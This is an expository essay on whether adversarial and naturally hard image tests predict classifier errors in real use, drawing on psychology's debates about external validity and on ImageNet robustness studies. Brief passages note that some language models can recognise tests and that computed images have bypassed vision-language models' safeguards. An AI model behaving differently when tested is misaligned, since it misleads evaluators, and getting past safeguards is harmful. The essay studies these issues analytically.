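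The distortion in ImageNet-A is surely milder, because ResNet-50 uses many cues at once. But a model's score on a filtered set still depends partly on how much it relies on the same cues as the model used for filtering, and those cues may work well in ordinary use.

Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" much more loosely, for how closely an experiment resembles everyday life. In their critique of the "real-world approach", Holleman and colleagues list uses of the term for stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, often without a definition. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) mention the loose sense in machine learning too, in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, as a name for how a model will work among the people and software around it. In the loose sense, a photograph of a real dragonfly has more ecological validity than a picture of a panda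 with noise added. Brunswik's sense doesn't apply to a single photograph, because a correlation can't be calculated from one case.

### What has to carry over

Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the effect within the study. For external validity, Campbell and his later co-authors Thomas Cook and William Shadish considered how units, treatments, outcomes and settings may differ between a study and its target. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, credit the list of these four to a 1982 work by Cronbach and Shapiro, and add mechanisms and time.

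All six apply to the cat in the envelope. The unit was ResNet18, and another network may not share its error. The treatment was a pasted picture of a cat, but in use it would be a live cat on the table. The outcome was a rise in the share of envelopes labelled "carton", but a postal company would care about misrouted mail. The setting was a folder of image files, with no phone camera and no clerk to catch mistakes. The mechanism is whatever connects cats with cartons inside the network, and it might produce other errors even if this one never recurs. As for time, the company may replace the network next year.

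A real cause may produce its effect only under certain conditions. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give the example of a match, which needs dry leaves, oxygen and no rain to start a forest fire. A fire can also start without a match. They also describe Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other researchers could not reproduce the result, even with drugs shipped from Boston, until they went there to learn how to store, handle and inject them. The original team had not known which details were essential. A pasted cat may similarly need a certain size, contrast or background, and a search that keeps only the best patches could easily favour ones that depend on such details.

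Findley and colleagues also separate two kinds of inference that are often confused. *Generalisability* is whether a finding holds in the population the sample came from, and *transportability* is whether it holds in a different population. A random sample of iNaturalist's dragonfly photographs supports a conclusion about iNaturalist's other dragonfly photographs. To apply that conclusion to pictures from a gardening app, a developer would need reason to think that the two collections are alike in whatever affects the classifier. Social scientists are not especially careful about external validity themselves. When Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 journals, about 65 percent at least touched on it, but very few had a section on it.

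### The quarrel over realism

Some psychologists reject the demand for realism altogether. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that many experimenters never intended to generalise to everyday life. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. An effect may even be more impressive because it appears under conditions that ought to prevent it.

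His best-known example is Harry Harlow's experiment in which infant monkeys could choose between a "mother" made of wire mesh and one made of terry cloth. Wild monkeys meet neither, but Harlow was testing the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger. The monkeys preferred the cloth mother, which counted against that theory.

This is a good defence of the panda image with added noise. Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether a leading classifier could fail under a change that nobody can see, and whether many small changes adding up in a nearly linear system would explain the failure. Neither question requires the noise to occur in nature. But anyone who uses this defence gives up the claim that the experiment alone predicts errors in use.

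In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) attacked colleagues who wanted to study memory in natural settings. They argued that realistic methods can produce results that don't generalize, and that artificial methods can produce results that do. One of their targets was a psychologist who kept records during a 47-day cycling tour of Scandinavia. About three months later, he asked his wife how often each of 27 kinds of event had occurred, such as posting a card. Her answers were more accurate than the guesses of people who had not been on the trip. Banaji and Crowder thought a simple laboratory experiment would have shown the same and more, with better controls.

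Their example of the opposite combination is a set of laboratory experiments with word lists, which found that people can hold fewer words in immediate memory when the words take longer to say. Ellis and Hennelley noticed that Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower than English ones on the digit-memory part of intelligence tests but not on other parts, and field studies confirmed this. The artificial experiments were useful in the field because they yielded a principle that researchers then tested there. For pixel-level attacks, the equivalent would be a principle that correctly predicts which ordinary photographs a classifier will get wrong.

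In *External Validity Is More than Skin Deep* (1982), Leonard Berkowitz and Edward Donnerstein argued that whether the results of aggression experiments carry over to the world is an empirical question. They thought the answer depends more on what the situation means to the subjects than on how lifelike it looks. For a classifier, the counterpart to meaning would be the features it detects. A network may recognize a pasted cat that looks fake to a person, or fail to recognize a real one.

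There is also serious evidence for the opposing view. *Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) cites research on the visual cortex. Early experimenters showed simple edges to anaesthetised cats and obtained an orderly account of how the cells respond. Those cells behave quite differently with natural scenes, and one pair of researchers estimated that science understands only 10 to 20 percent of how the area works under normal conditions. *Keep it real* explains this by arguing that natural variables occur together in only a small subset of the possible combinations. An experimenter who fixes some variables and shuffles others may unintentionally create combinations outside that subset. By this argument, the envelope with the pasted cat may also fall outside it, even though every piece of the image came from a camera.

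But realism alone does not fix the problem. Holleman and colleagues discuss a study in which pairs of people baked a cake and seldom looked at each other. Its investigators compared this with other "real-world" studies and concluded that they could not say how much people look at a partner in any given real-world interaction. Holleman and colleagues reply that "real-world interaction" was never a single category. They would rather have researchers study attention during cake-baking and attention in waiting rooms, then see what the two have in common. Hammond was harsher, calling phrases such as "real life" "low-grade escape mechanisms" because they let people avoid defining where their results should apply.

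In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2019) argues that even asking whether a result has external validity encourages poor reasoning. He prefers to reason about the system of interest and the evidence that bears on it. For a mail sorter, that would mean starting with the company's own envelopes and asking what an experiment with pasted cats adds.

Brunswik seems right about claims about how often a failure occurs, which need a sample from the population of inputs they describe. Mook seems right about claims that a failure is possible or has a certain cause. People who say that naturalistic findings "better predict deployment failures" usually have evidence that a failure is possible or has a certain cause, but they draw a conclusion about how often it will occur.

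### How well have laboratory results held up?

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) tested whether effects found in the laboratory match those found in the field. They took 38 pairs of average effects, each with one from the laboratory and one from the field, from 21 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). The topics included aggression, leadership, memory and depression. The laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73, and the researchers concluded that psychological laboratories generally produce truths and not trivialities.

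Laboratory and field results for the same effect could still differ widely. Anonymity made people more aggressive in both settings, by 0.57 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. But flattery and similar tactics improved evaluations of the person using them by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies and slightly worsened them in the field.

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, extended the comparison to 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. After he removed one outlier, the overall correlation was 0.71, close to the earlier figure. But it varied greatly between subfields, and between large and small effects:

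| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 14% (30 of 215) |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% (2 of 71) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% (21 of 80) |
| Small effects | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large effects | 0.83 | 3% |

Without industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. Part of the gap between the two main subfields arises because social psychologists study more small effects. Fradera (2012) notes in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* that a small effect can change direction much more easily than a large one. Subfield averages can also mislead. Leadership research reversed the usual order, with a correlation of 0.93 in meta-analyses by social psychologists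 and 0.63 in those by organisational psychologists, though each figure rests on ten pairs or fewer.

A high correlation also leaves a lot of room for error about size. On average, Mitchell's laboratory and field effects were equally large, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, and they differed by only 0.01. But the standard deviation of the differences was 0.18. A forecast for a single topic could therefore easily miss by as much as the whole of a typical effect. In the terms used earlier for model tests, psychologists have fairly good evidence that a laboratory effect will recur in the same direction, and that larger effects will tend to be larger in the field. They have much weaker evidence for any particular rate. (The ranking here is of effects, whereas a developer wants to rank models.)

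Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed parallel lab and field experiments and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between their results. They warn that researchers construct such comparisons ad hoc, which may distort the figure.

Using 0.7 as a forecast for adversarial tests would be a mistake. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that they could include only topics with enough research for a meta-analysis, which are probably the successful ones, and that averaging many studies removes the quirks of each. An adversarial finding is usually a single result, and an extreme one by design. Mitchell's large effects held up best, but that is weak grounds for trusting the patches with the highest success rates, because no psychologist had picked those effects from hundreds of thousands of candidates for their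 size.

### Four tests side by side

The table applies these ideas to four ways of testing an image classifier. The row on cues uses Brunswik's original sense of ecological validity.

| | Pixel-level perturbation | Copy/paste attack | Filtered natural photographs | Random sample of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Often a model whose internals the tester can read | Often the same | Any model, though the filtering model scores zero | The deployed model |
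| Treatment | A computed change within a numerical limit | A natural image pasted into another | None | None |
| Outcome | A changed label | A rise in the share given a chosen wrong label | The share of correct labels | The share of errors, once people have checked the answers |
| Setting | Image files | Image files | Real scenes, but outside the product | The product itself |
| Situations | Typical of a dataset before the change, very rare after it | Combinations chosen for their effect | Only scenes that defeated a model | As frequent as in use |
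| Correlations between cues and objects | Mostly intact in the photograph beneath the noise | Broken by the pasting | Skewed against the filtering model's cues | Intact |
| What the test supports best | The model can fail this way | This object can cause this error | Scenes like these can defeat such models | The model currently fails about this often |

The two middle columns hold the naturalistic findings. These improve on the findings in the first column in treatment or setting, but they do not represent the situations of use any better. Brunswik wrote that there is usually little technical basis for telling whether an experiment is typical of nature or "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". A photograph selected by filtering shows a real scene but may still be atypical of what a model meets in use.

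A random sample of real use also has weaknesses. Nastase and colleagues concede that representative sampling may give little statistical power for rare events, and the worst errors may be rare. It is also poor at finding causes, because natural cues occur together. If a model labels three envelopes "carton", and all three were photographed beside a cat on a dark kitchen table, nobody can tell from those photographs whether the cat, the table or the darkness caused the errors. But the sample has shown which cues to investigate, and a tester could begin to separate them with an artificial test, such as pasting the same cat into well-lit photographs of envelopes.

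### Where a model differs from a human subject

Testing a model differs from running a psychology experiment in several ways, some of which favour the tester. Shadish and colleagues describe an effect as the difference between what happened after a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe both. Their example is a diet that prevents brain damage in infants with a certain genetic disease, since no infant can both follow the diet from birth and not follow it. A tester can show the same network the same envelope with and without the cat, and the network doesn't change in between, so testers need almost none of the effort that psychologists put into internal validity.

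The tester may also be able to examine the same model that people will use, and then doesn't need to generalize from one model to another. If users and the law allow it, the operator of a deployed classifier can store its inputs and sample from them, whereas Brunswik's critics said that nobody could sample situations.

Populations of models differ from populations of people because a thousand copies of ResNet18 count as only one subject and because developers keep replacing their models. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) apply the psychologists' categories to research on large models, but they use external validity mainly to mean whether a finding about one way of training a model holds for another. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing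 power, but several others found that such predictions fail when the mixture of training data changes. A test result may therefore not hold for the next release, even if users and their photographs stay the same.

Testers can also search for a model's failures far more aggressively than a psychologist can search for a person's. A psychologist cannot calculate which tiny change to a picture would most increase a student's error, or show the student 265,000 patches and keep the worst ten. Psychology's record of successful generalisation comes from experiments that did not use this kind of search.

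The last difference is that subjects in a study may guess its purpose. Martin Orne, an American psychologist, called the cues that reveal what a study is meant to show *demand characteristics*. Subjects who pick up on them may behave differently, often to be helpful, and the result then reflects their guess. One way to avoid this is to hide the test. Banaji and Crowder describe an experiment by Wanner that tested whether people forget the exact wording of a text sooner than its gist. Wanner tested subjects without warning on a sentence from what they took to be the instructions, and they showed this pattern more strongly than subjects in the original laboratory study.

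This problem doesn't arise with the panda and the envelope, because an ordinary image classifier can't recognise that it is in an experiment. It can arise with language models, some of which can recognise a test. Developers can also introduce it, because they know which tests others will use to judge their models. König and colleagues cite evidence that developers increasingly choose training data to reflect benchmark tasks. A model trained that way may do better on the test than its performance elsewhere would justify, even if it can't tell a test from ordinary use.

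## Does resistance to pixel-level perturbations predict accuracy on unmodified images?

Researchers have tested one version of the ranking claim on many image classifiers. They measured how well each model withstands pixel-level perturbations, then checked whether the more resistant models were also more accurate on unmodified photographs. If so, tests like the noisy panda could help a developer choose a model, even though such noise will never occur by chance. The photographs came from other test sets rather than products in use, so a positive result wouldn't show that resistance predicts accuracy after deployment. But if resistance doesn't predict accuracy on other test sets, it probably doesn't predict accuracy in a product either.

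### Taking out ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues use two models to explain the main difficulty. The first model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on an ordinary test set to 75 percent on a shifted one, while the second's falls from 90 percent to 76 percent. The second model ranks higher on shifted accuracy even though it lost 14 points to the shift and the first lost only 5. Its narrow lead seems to come from being more accurate in general, not from being more robust to the shift.

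To separate the two, they collect standard models, which nobody had trained for robustness or on extra data, and fit a curve $\beta$ through their results. The curve gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given ordinary accuracy. *Effective robustness* is how far a model lies above or below it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that standard models with 80 percent ordinary accuracy usually reach 68 percent on the shifted set, and those with 90 percent usually reach 80 percent. The first model then has an effective robustness of 7 points, and the second has one of −4 points.

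A model can gain effective robustness while getting worse at everything, as long as its shifted accuracy falls less than the curve predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, which compares a treated model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

If someone had made the first model by retraining a standard one that scored 88 and 78 percent, the first model's relative robustness would be −3. The retraining would have produced 7 points of effective robustness but more errors on both test sets.

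Effective robustness doesn't determine which of two finished models a developer should release. If users' photographs resemble the shifted set, the second model is still better by one point. The measure is useful for judging tests, because a test that predicts effective robustness provides information that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

A test can look more predictive than it is when researchers don't control for accuracy on unmodified images. Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between a model's accuracy on pictures with altered colours and its steadiness from one video frame to the next. Taori and colleagues later controlled for accuracy on unmodified images and found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute part of the difference to the missing control and part to how the two teams prepared their videos.

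### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their pixel-level attacks altered each image in 100 small gradient steps, keeping the total change within a set limit after each one. The limits were 0.5/255 and 2/255 for $p=\infty$, well below the common 8/255, and two similarly small values for $p=2$. They also applied 38 kinds of *corruption*, meaning damage that isn't designed to fool the model, such as random noise, blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression.

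The study's main set of unmodified images was ImageNetV2. Three of the study's authors had helped build it from new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, yet models consistently do worse on it than on the original. Among the models with some robustness treatment or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to pixel-level attacks and 0.24 with resistance to corruptions. Neither measure predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-A either.

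Five of the models illustrate the result. The third column averages accuracy over the four attacks.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under pixel-level attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 21% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 73% | 44% | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained against attacks of up to 8/255 | 48% | 47% | 1.4 |
| EfficientNet-B5 trained partly on attacked images | 84% | 50% | 0.5 |
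| ResNeXt-101 first trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 83% | 30% | 1.6 |

Developers used *adversarial training* on the third model, which means they altered its training images to fool it as it learned and trained it to label them correctly anyway. The attacks in this test lower its accuracy by only about a point. The same attacks lower the Instagram model's accuracy by more than 50 points, but that model has slightly more effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and is far more accurate on ordinary photographs. Ranking the two by resistance to attack would favor the adversarially trained model, which mislabels about half of ordinary photographs.

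The near-zero correlation on ImageNetV2 doesn't rule out a relationship, because models differed very little after accounting for ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy explained almost all the variation between standard models ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00), and effective robustness ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points across all the models listed with a value. Sampling error probably accounts for much of the variation in that range. The study is better evidence that pixel-level resistance brings no large benefit on ImageNetV2 than that the two properties are unrelated.

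Training on more data was the only treatment that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but it didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

### How far ordinary accuracy goes

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how well a model's ordinary accuracy alone predicts its accuracy on other data. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, on pairs of test sets. As in the earlier study, they rescaled accuracy so that a gain near 100 percent counts for more than the same gain near 50. On this scale, the models' accuracies on the two test sets in a pair often fell almost perfectly on a straight line.

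For ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation among 219 models. In a more practical case, Miller and colleagues took models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model on the region of the world where it performed worst. The line still accounted for 98 percent of the variation among 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source generally moved it along the line but not off it.

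This strongly supports using ordinary accuracy to rank models, since a developer only needs to know that the line slopes upward. Predicting how many errors a model will make is harder, because the lines didn't follow the diagonal where both accuracies are equal. A developer needs labelled data from the new setting to find out where the line lies.

The line fit some datasets less well. With photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, it accounted for 88 percent of the variation among models pre-trained on ImageNet, but only 54 percent among models trained from scratch. It fit very poorly when models had to detect tumours in images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and models with 95 percent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent (no better than guessing) to 95 percent on images from a new one. Miller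 and colleagues also found a weak relationship for some artificial corruptions, most notably random noise.

A second test would be most valuable in cases like the tumour images, where ordinary accuracy leaves much uncertain about how a model will perform on new images. Taori and colleagues found the near-zero correlation on ImageNetV2, where ordinary accuracy already predicts performance well.

### Video frames and renditions

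Resistance to pixel-level perturbations predicted effective robustness on some unmodified images. Taori and colleagues used two collections of video in which people had checked that neighbouring frames looked alike. They scored each classifier on a central frame, then on a group of up to 20 neighbours, where one wrong label made the whole group count as an error. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one collection and 4.9 on the other.

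The next table shows how resistance to attacks and corruptions correlates with effective robustness on six sets of unmodified images. Its first row differs slightly from the figures above because resistance is also expressed here as effective robustness.

| Unmodified images | Pixel-level attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.19 | 0.06 |
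| Single frames, ImageNet videos | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Single frames, YouTube videos | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, ImageNet videos | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, YouTube videos | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The high correlations in the last two rows seem to come largely from the adversarially trained models. They also make sense because both tests allow a small change to a picture and count the worst result, although the change comes from the camera in one test and an optimiser in the other. The camera images are natural in content and arrangement, but the test uses the worst frame from each group, which an app that labels one frame at a time would receive only occasionally.

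The gains also came with lower accuracy. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on the ImageNet videos and 3.9 on the YouTube videos. But their average accuracy on the worst frames was lower than the original network's, by 8.5 points on the ImageNet videos and 0.7 on the YouTube videos. The trained networks were more consistent from frame to frame, but they mislabeled more frames to begin with.

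Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model, which also had layers designed to remove noise from its internal signals, gained 22.7 points of effective robustness. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it also labeled more renditions correctly. Another model, trained partly on attacked images, labeled 57.8 percent of the renditions correctly, the best result for any model without extra training data. Some models trained on Instagram pictures scored higher, but those pictures may have included renditions.

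One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture, which differs between a painting of a dog and a photograph of one. But the benefit was not general, since the correlation between pixel-level resistance and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only about 0.3 across all the treated models.

A correlation also doesn't mean that training against a particular kind of damage will help. Resistance to brightness changes was among the better predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of up to 0.56, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightened and darkened pictures gained almost nothing on that dataset. Another model, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19. Such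 training sometimes helped, however. Training on JPEG-compressed pictures, for example, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on single YouTube frames by 6.3 points.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that pixel-level errors and errors under random noise have the same source. Their argument is geometric and concerns random noise much stronger than the perturbation added to the panda. Random noise as faint as that perturbation usually has no effect.

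Think of an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its $n$ pixel values, and suppose that a flat boundary separates the right answers from the errors. Random noise that changes each value by a typical amount $\sigma$ produces copies that lie near the surface of a sphere around the original, with radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The boundary cuts a cap off this sphere, and the cap's share of the surface is the error rate under noise, $\mu$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A flat cut that removes even 1 percent of the surface must therefore pass very near the centre, where the original image is. The distance from the image to the nearest error is

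$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the area to its left. For 1 percent, this is about −2.33.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original image. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Random noise has to be much larger than a computed perturbation, which goes straight to the boundary, because almost all of the noise points in directions that don't lead there.

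Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula predicts the distance to their nearest errors. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. In one example, noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024.

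They also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of images with random noise wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance to an error can exceed this bound only if the error rate under noise falls.

If the argument is right, the noise computed for the panda image reveals a weakness that a grainy photograph could also expose. A pixel-level test would then help predict ordinary failures on grainy photographs, which Miller and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy predicts poorly. The second model in the table above fits the argument. Its developers trained it on random noise, and its accuracy under computed attacks was twice that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

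However, the link doesn't hold for every kind of damage. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, adversarial training helped with noise and blur but hurt with fog and low contrast. At the lowest contrast, the adversarially trained network got 55 percent right and the ordinary one about 85 percent. Resistance to noise can also be very narrow. An ImageNet network trained on noise got 57 percent of very noisy pictures right, but only 10 percent when the same pictures were compressed as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference. On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise. All of these tests used altered images, so they don't show how the same networks would do on unmodified photographs.

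Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks fail under random noise only when it is very strong. This is consistent with the geometry, but it limits how much a pixel-level test can help forecast failures. The distance to the nearest error gives an error rate only when the type and strength of the noise are known, so a developer would still have to measure how grainy users' photographs are.

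### Can better corruptions be chosen?

Resistance to corruptions predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 somewhat better than resistance to pixel-level attacks did, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.24. The usual collections may contain too many corruptions of the same kind. A model that resists one type of noise often resists others, so a collection with several types of noise mostly measures resistance to noise.

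In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tried to correct this imbalance. They trained a separate network on each of 40 corruptions. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training on each made a network more resistant to the other. They then sorted the corruptions by their patterns of overlap into six groups, most of which had an obvious theme, such as blur, lighting or colour.

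Next they randomly assembled thousands of small test collections and compared 21 models' losses on each with their losses on five sets of unmodified images. For collections of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.72 when the corruptions came from all six groups and 0.67 when they came from only two. Collections with three corruptions from every group averaged 0.75. Two existing collections, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, averaged 0.65 and 0.70. Balancing the groups seems to help, though both existing collections correlated more strongly with losses on ImageNetV2 than the balanced ones did.

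These correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller on every test for models that are better in general. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but their set includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101, and what appear to be the same two models scored 62 and 84 percent on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' list. The comparison between collections is still informative, because Laugros and colleagues ran every test on the same models. But a correlation of 0.75 doesn't show that any of the collections is a better predictor than ordinary accuracy. Laugros and colleagues also left out computed attacks, so their results can't show that resistance to pixel-level perturbations predicts accuracy on unmodified images.

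### Language and vision-language models

Results are similarly mixed for models that process language. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the models' accuracy on sentences from other sources and their resistance to attacks that swap characters or words, the closest equivalent in text to pixel-level noise.

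Discarding the 90 percent of training examples that were easiest for simple models raised average accuracy on the other sources from 62 to 66 percent. It also lowered accuracy on the original source from 90 to 63 percent and reduced resistance to all six kinds of prepared attack. Adding a second collection of training sentences, by contrast, slightly improved accuracy on other sources and made the model more resistant to most of the attacks. Accuracy on other sources and resistance to attacks can therefore change in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on what the developer changes, so a developer couldn't tell from the attack results alone whether accuracy had improved.

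For vision-language models, the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues is consistent with the ImageNet results. Its 22 models included six versions of CLIP that developers had fine-tuned on attacked images. These six averaged 34 percent accuracy on ImageNet-A and 32 percent on photographs of objects that someone had labeled with a misleading word. Standard CLIP did better on both, and SigLIP2, a family of models trained with a different method, did best.

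The audit is weaker evidence than Taori and colleagues' study because it compares averages for whole families and doesn't calculate effective robustness. Jia and colleagues describe ordinary ImageNet accuracy as comparable across the families, but they also say the robust versions often did worse on standard benchmarks, so some of the gap may be a general loss of accuracy. Both sets of photographs were also chosen or made to be difficult, so the results may not apply to the pictures most users upload.

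Ordinary accuracy may be less informative for these models than for ImageNet classifiers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of visual corruption on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. If ordinary accuracy is also a weak predictor of performance on new, unmodified photographs, a second test could improve predictions more than it could on ImageNetV2. So far, adversarial training has not made these models better on natural images, which seems to match the pattern from ImageNet classifiers. Confirming this would require comparing many models and controlling for ordinary accuracy.

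### Why a weak predictor can still be a security problem

Pixel-level attacks can still cause harm. The correlations describe how models differ on photographs that nobody chose or altered to cause an error. An attacker chooses the input, so the rarity of computed noise in ordinary photographs offers no protection. Resistance to these attacks has little to do with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but both matter to whoever deploys the model.

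A correlation across models can also be near zero when every model is vulnerable to attack. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76 to 21 percent under attacks that hardly anyone would see, and the Instagram model's fell from 83 to 30. Both would be unsafe wherever someone gains from a wrong label. Taori and colleagues call adversarial examples a security problem and warn against using their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues add that a model that makes errors under random corruption can't be secure, because an attacker could use one of those errors.

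The possible harm has grown as models do more than label pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) cites demonstrations in which computed images bypassed the safeguards of models that process pictures and text, leading them to produce unsafe output. It also lists attacks that transfer between models or need no access to a model's internals, so keeping a model's parameters secret is not a complete defence.

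Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images therefore depends on who supplies the images. The ResNet-50 trained against attacks of up to 8/255 would be a poor choice for an app that sorts its owner's holiday photographs, because it makes more than twice as many errors on ordinary images as the original model. The same model's 47 percent accuracy under attack might justify that loss in a filter that people try to slip banned pictures past. Even there, the EfficientNet trained partly on attacked images would be a better choice, because it is more accurate both on ordinary photographs and under these attacks.

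## Do deliberately hard natural images predict errors on other natural images?

Resistance to computed noise is a poor guide to which models do best on unmodified photographs. Hard, unaltered photographs seem a more promising test because they are already the kind of input a classifier receives in use. The best-studied collection is ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Scores on it depend heavily on how strong a model is compared with ResNet-50, which limits what they can predict about errors on other images.

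### The knee

Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their ordinary accuracy on the same 200 classes and found a line with a sharp bend, or "knee". Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5 percent expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, models lost less accuracy at first, but later models were slow to recover it.

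Selection against a single model is enough to produce such a curve. Suppose that the filtering model gets a share $e$ of a pool of photographs wrong, and that these errors become the test set. For any other model, let $k$ be the share it gets right among the photographs that the filtering model got right, and let $h$ be its score on the test set. Its accuracy on the whole pool is then

$$a=(1-e)\,k+e\,h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{a-(1-e)\,k}{e}.$$

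Weak models differ from each other mainly in $k$, but the test set contains none of the photographs used to calculate $k$. Strong models already get nearly all of those photographs right, so any further improvement has to come from $h$, and each one-point gain in $a$ requires a gain of $1/e$ points in $h$.

In an invented example, a filtering model gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and the 100 it gets wrong become the test set. Two weak models get 750 and 850 of the 1,000 right, including 3 and 4 of the test photographs, so they score 3 and 4 percent on the test set. Two strong models get 940 and 960 right, including 891 of the easy 900, so they score 49 and 69 percent. The ten-point difference between the weak models shrinks to one point, and the two-point difference between the strong models grows to twenty. About 11 percent of the dragonfly photographs remained after the ResNet-50 filter,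 which by this formula would turn each point of difference into about 9. That is fairly close to what Taori and colleagues found, but the comparison is rough because they measured ordinary accuracy on other photographs and people chose the final images by hand.

ImageNet-A can even reverse the order of models below the knee. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *ImageNet-Hard* that AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 56 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right and 1.75 percent of ImageNet-A, while their ResNet-50 gets 76 percent and 0.21 percent. This doesn't mean that AlexNet would make fewer errors after deployment.

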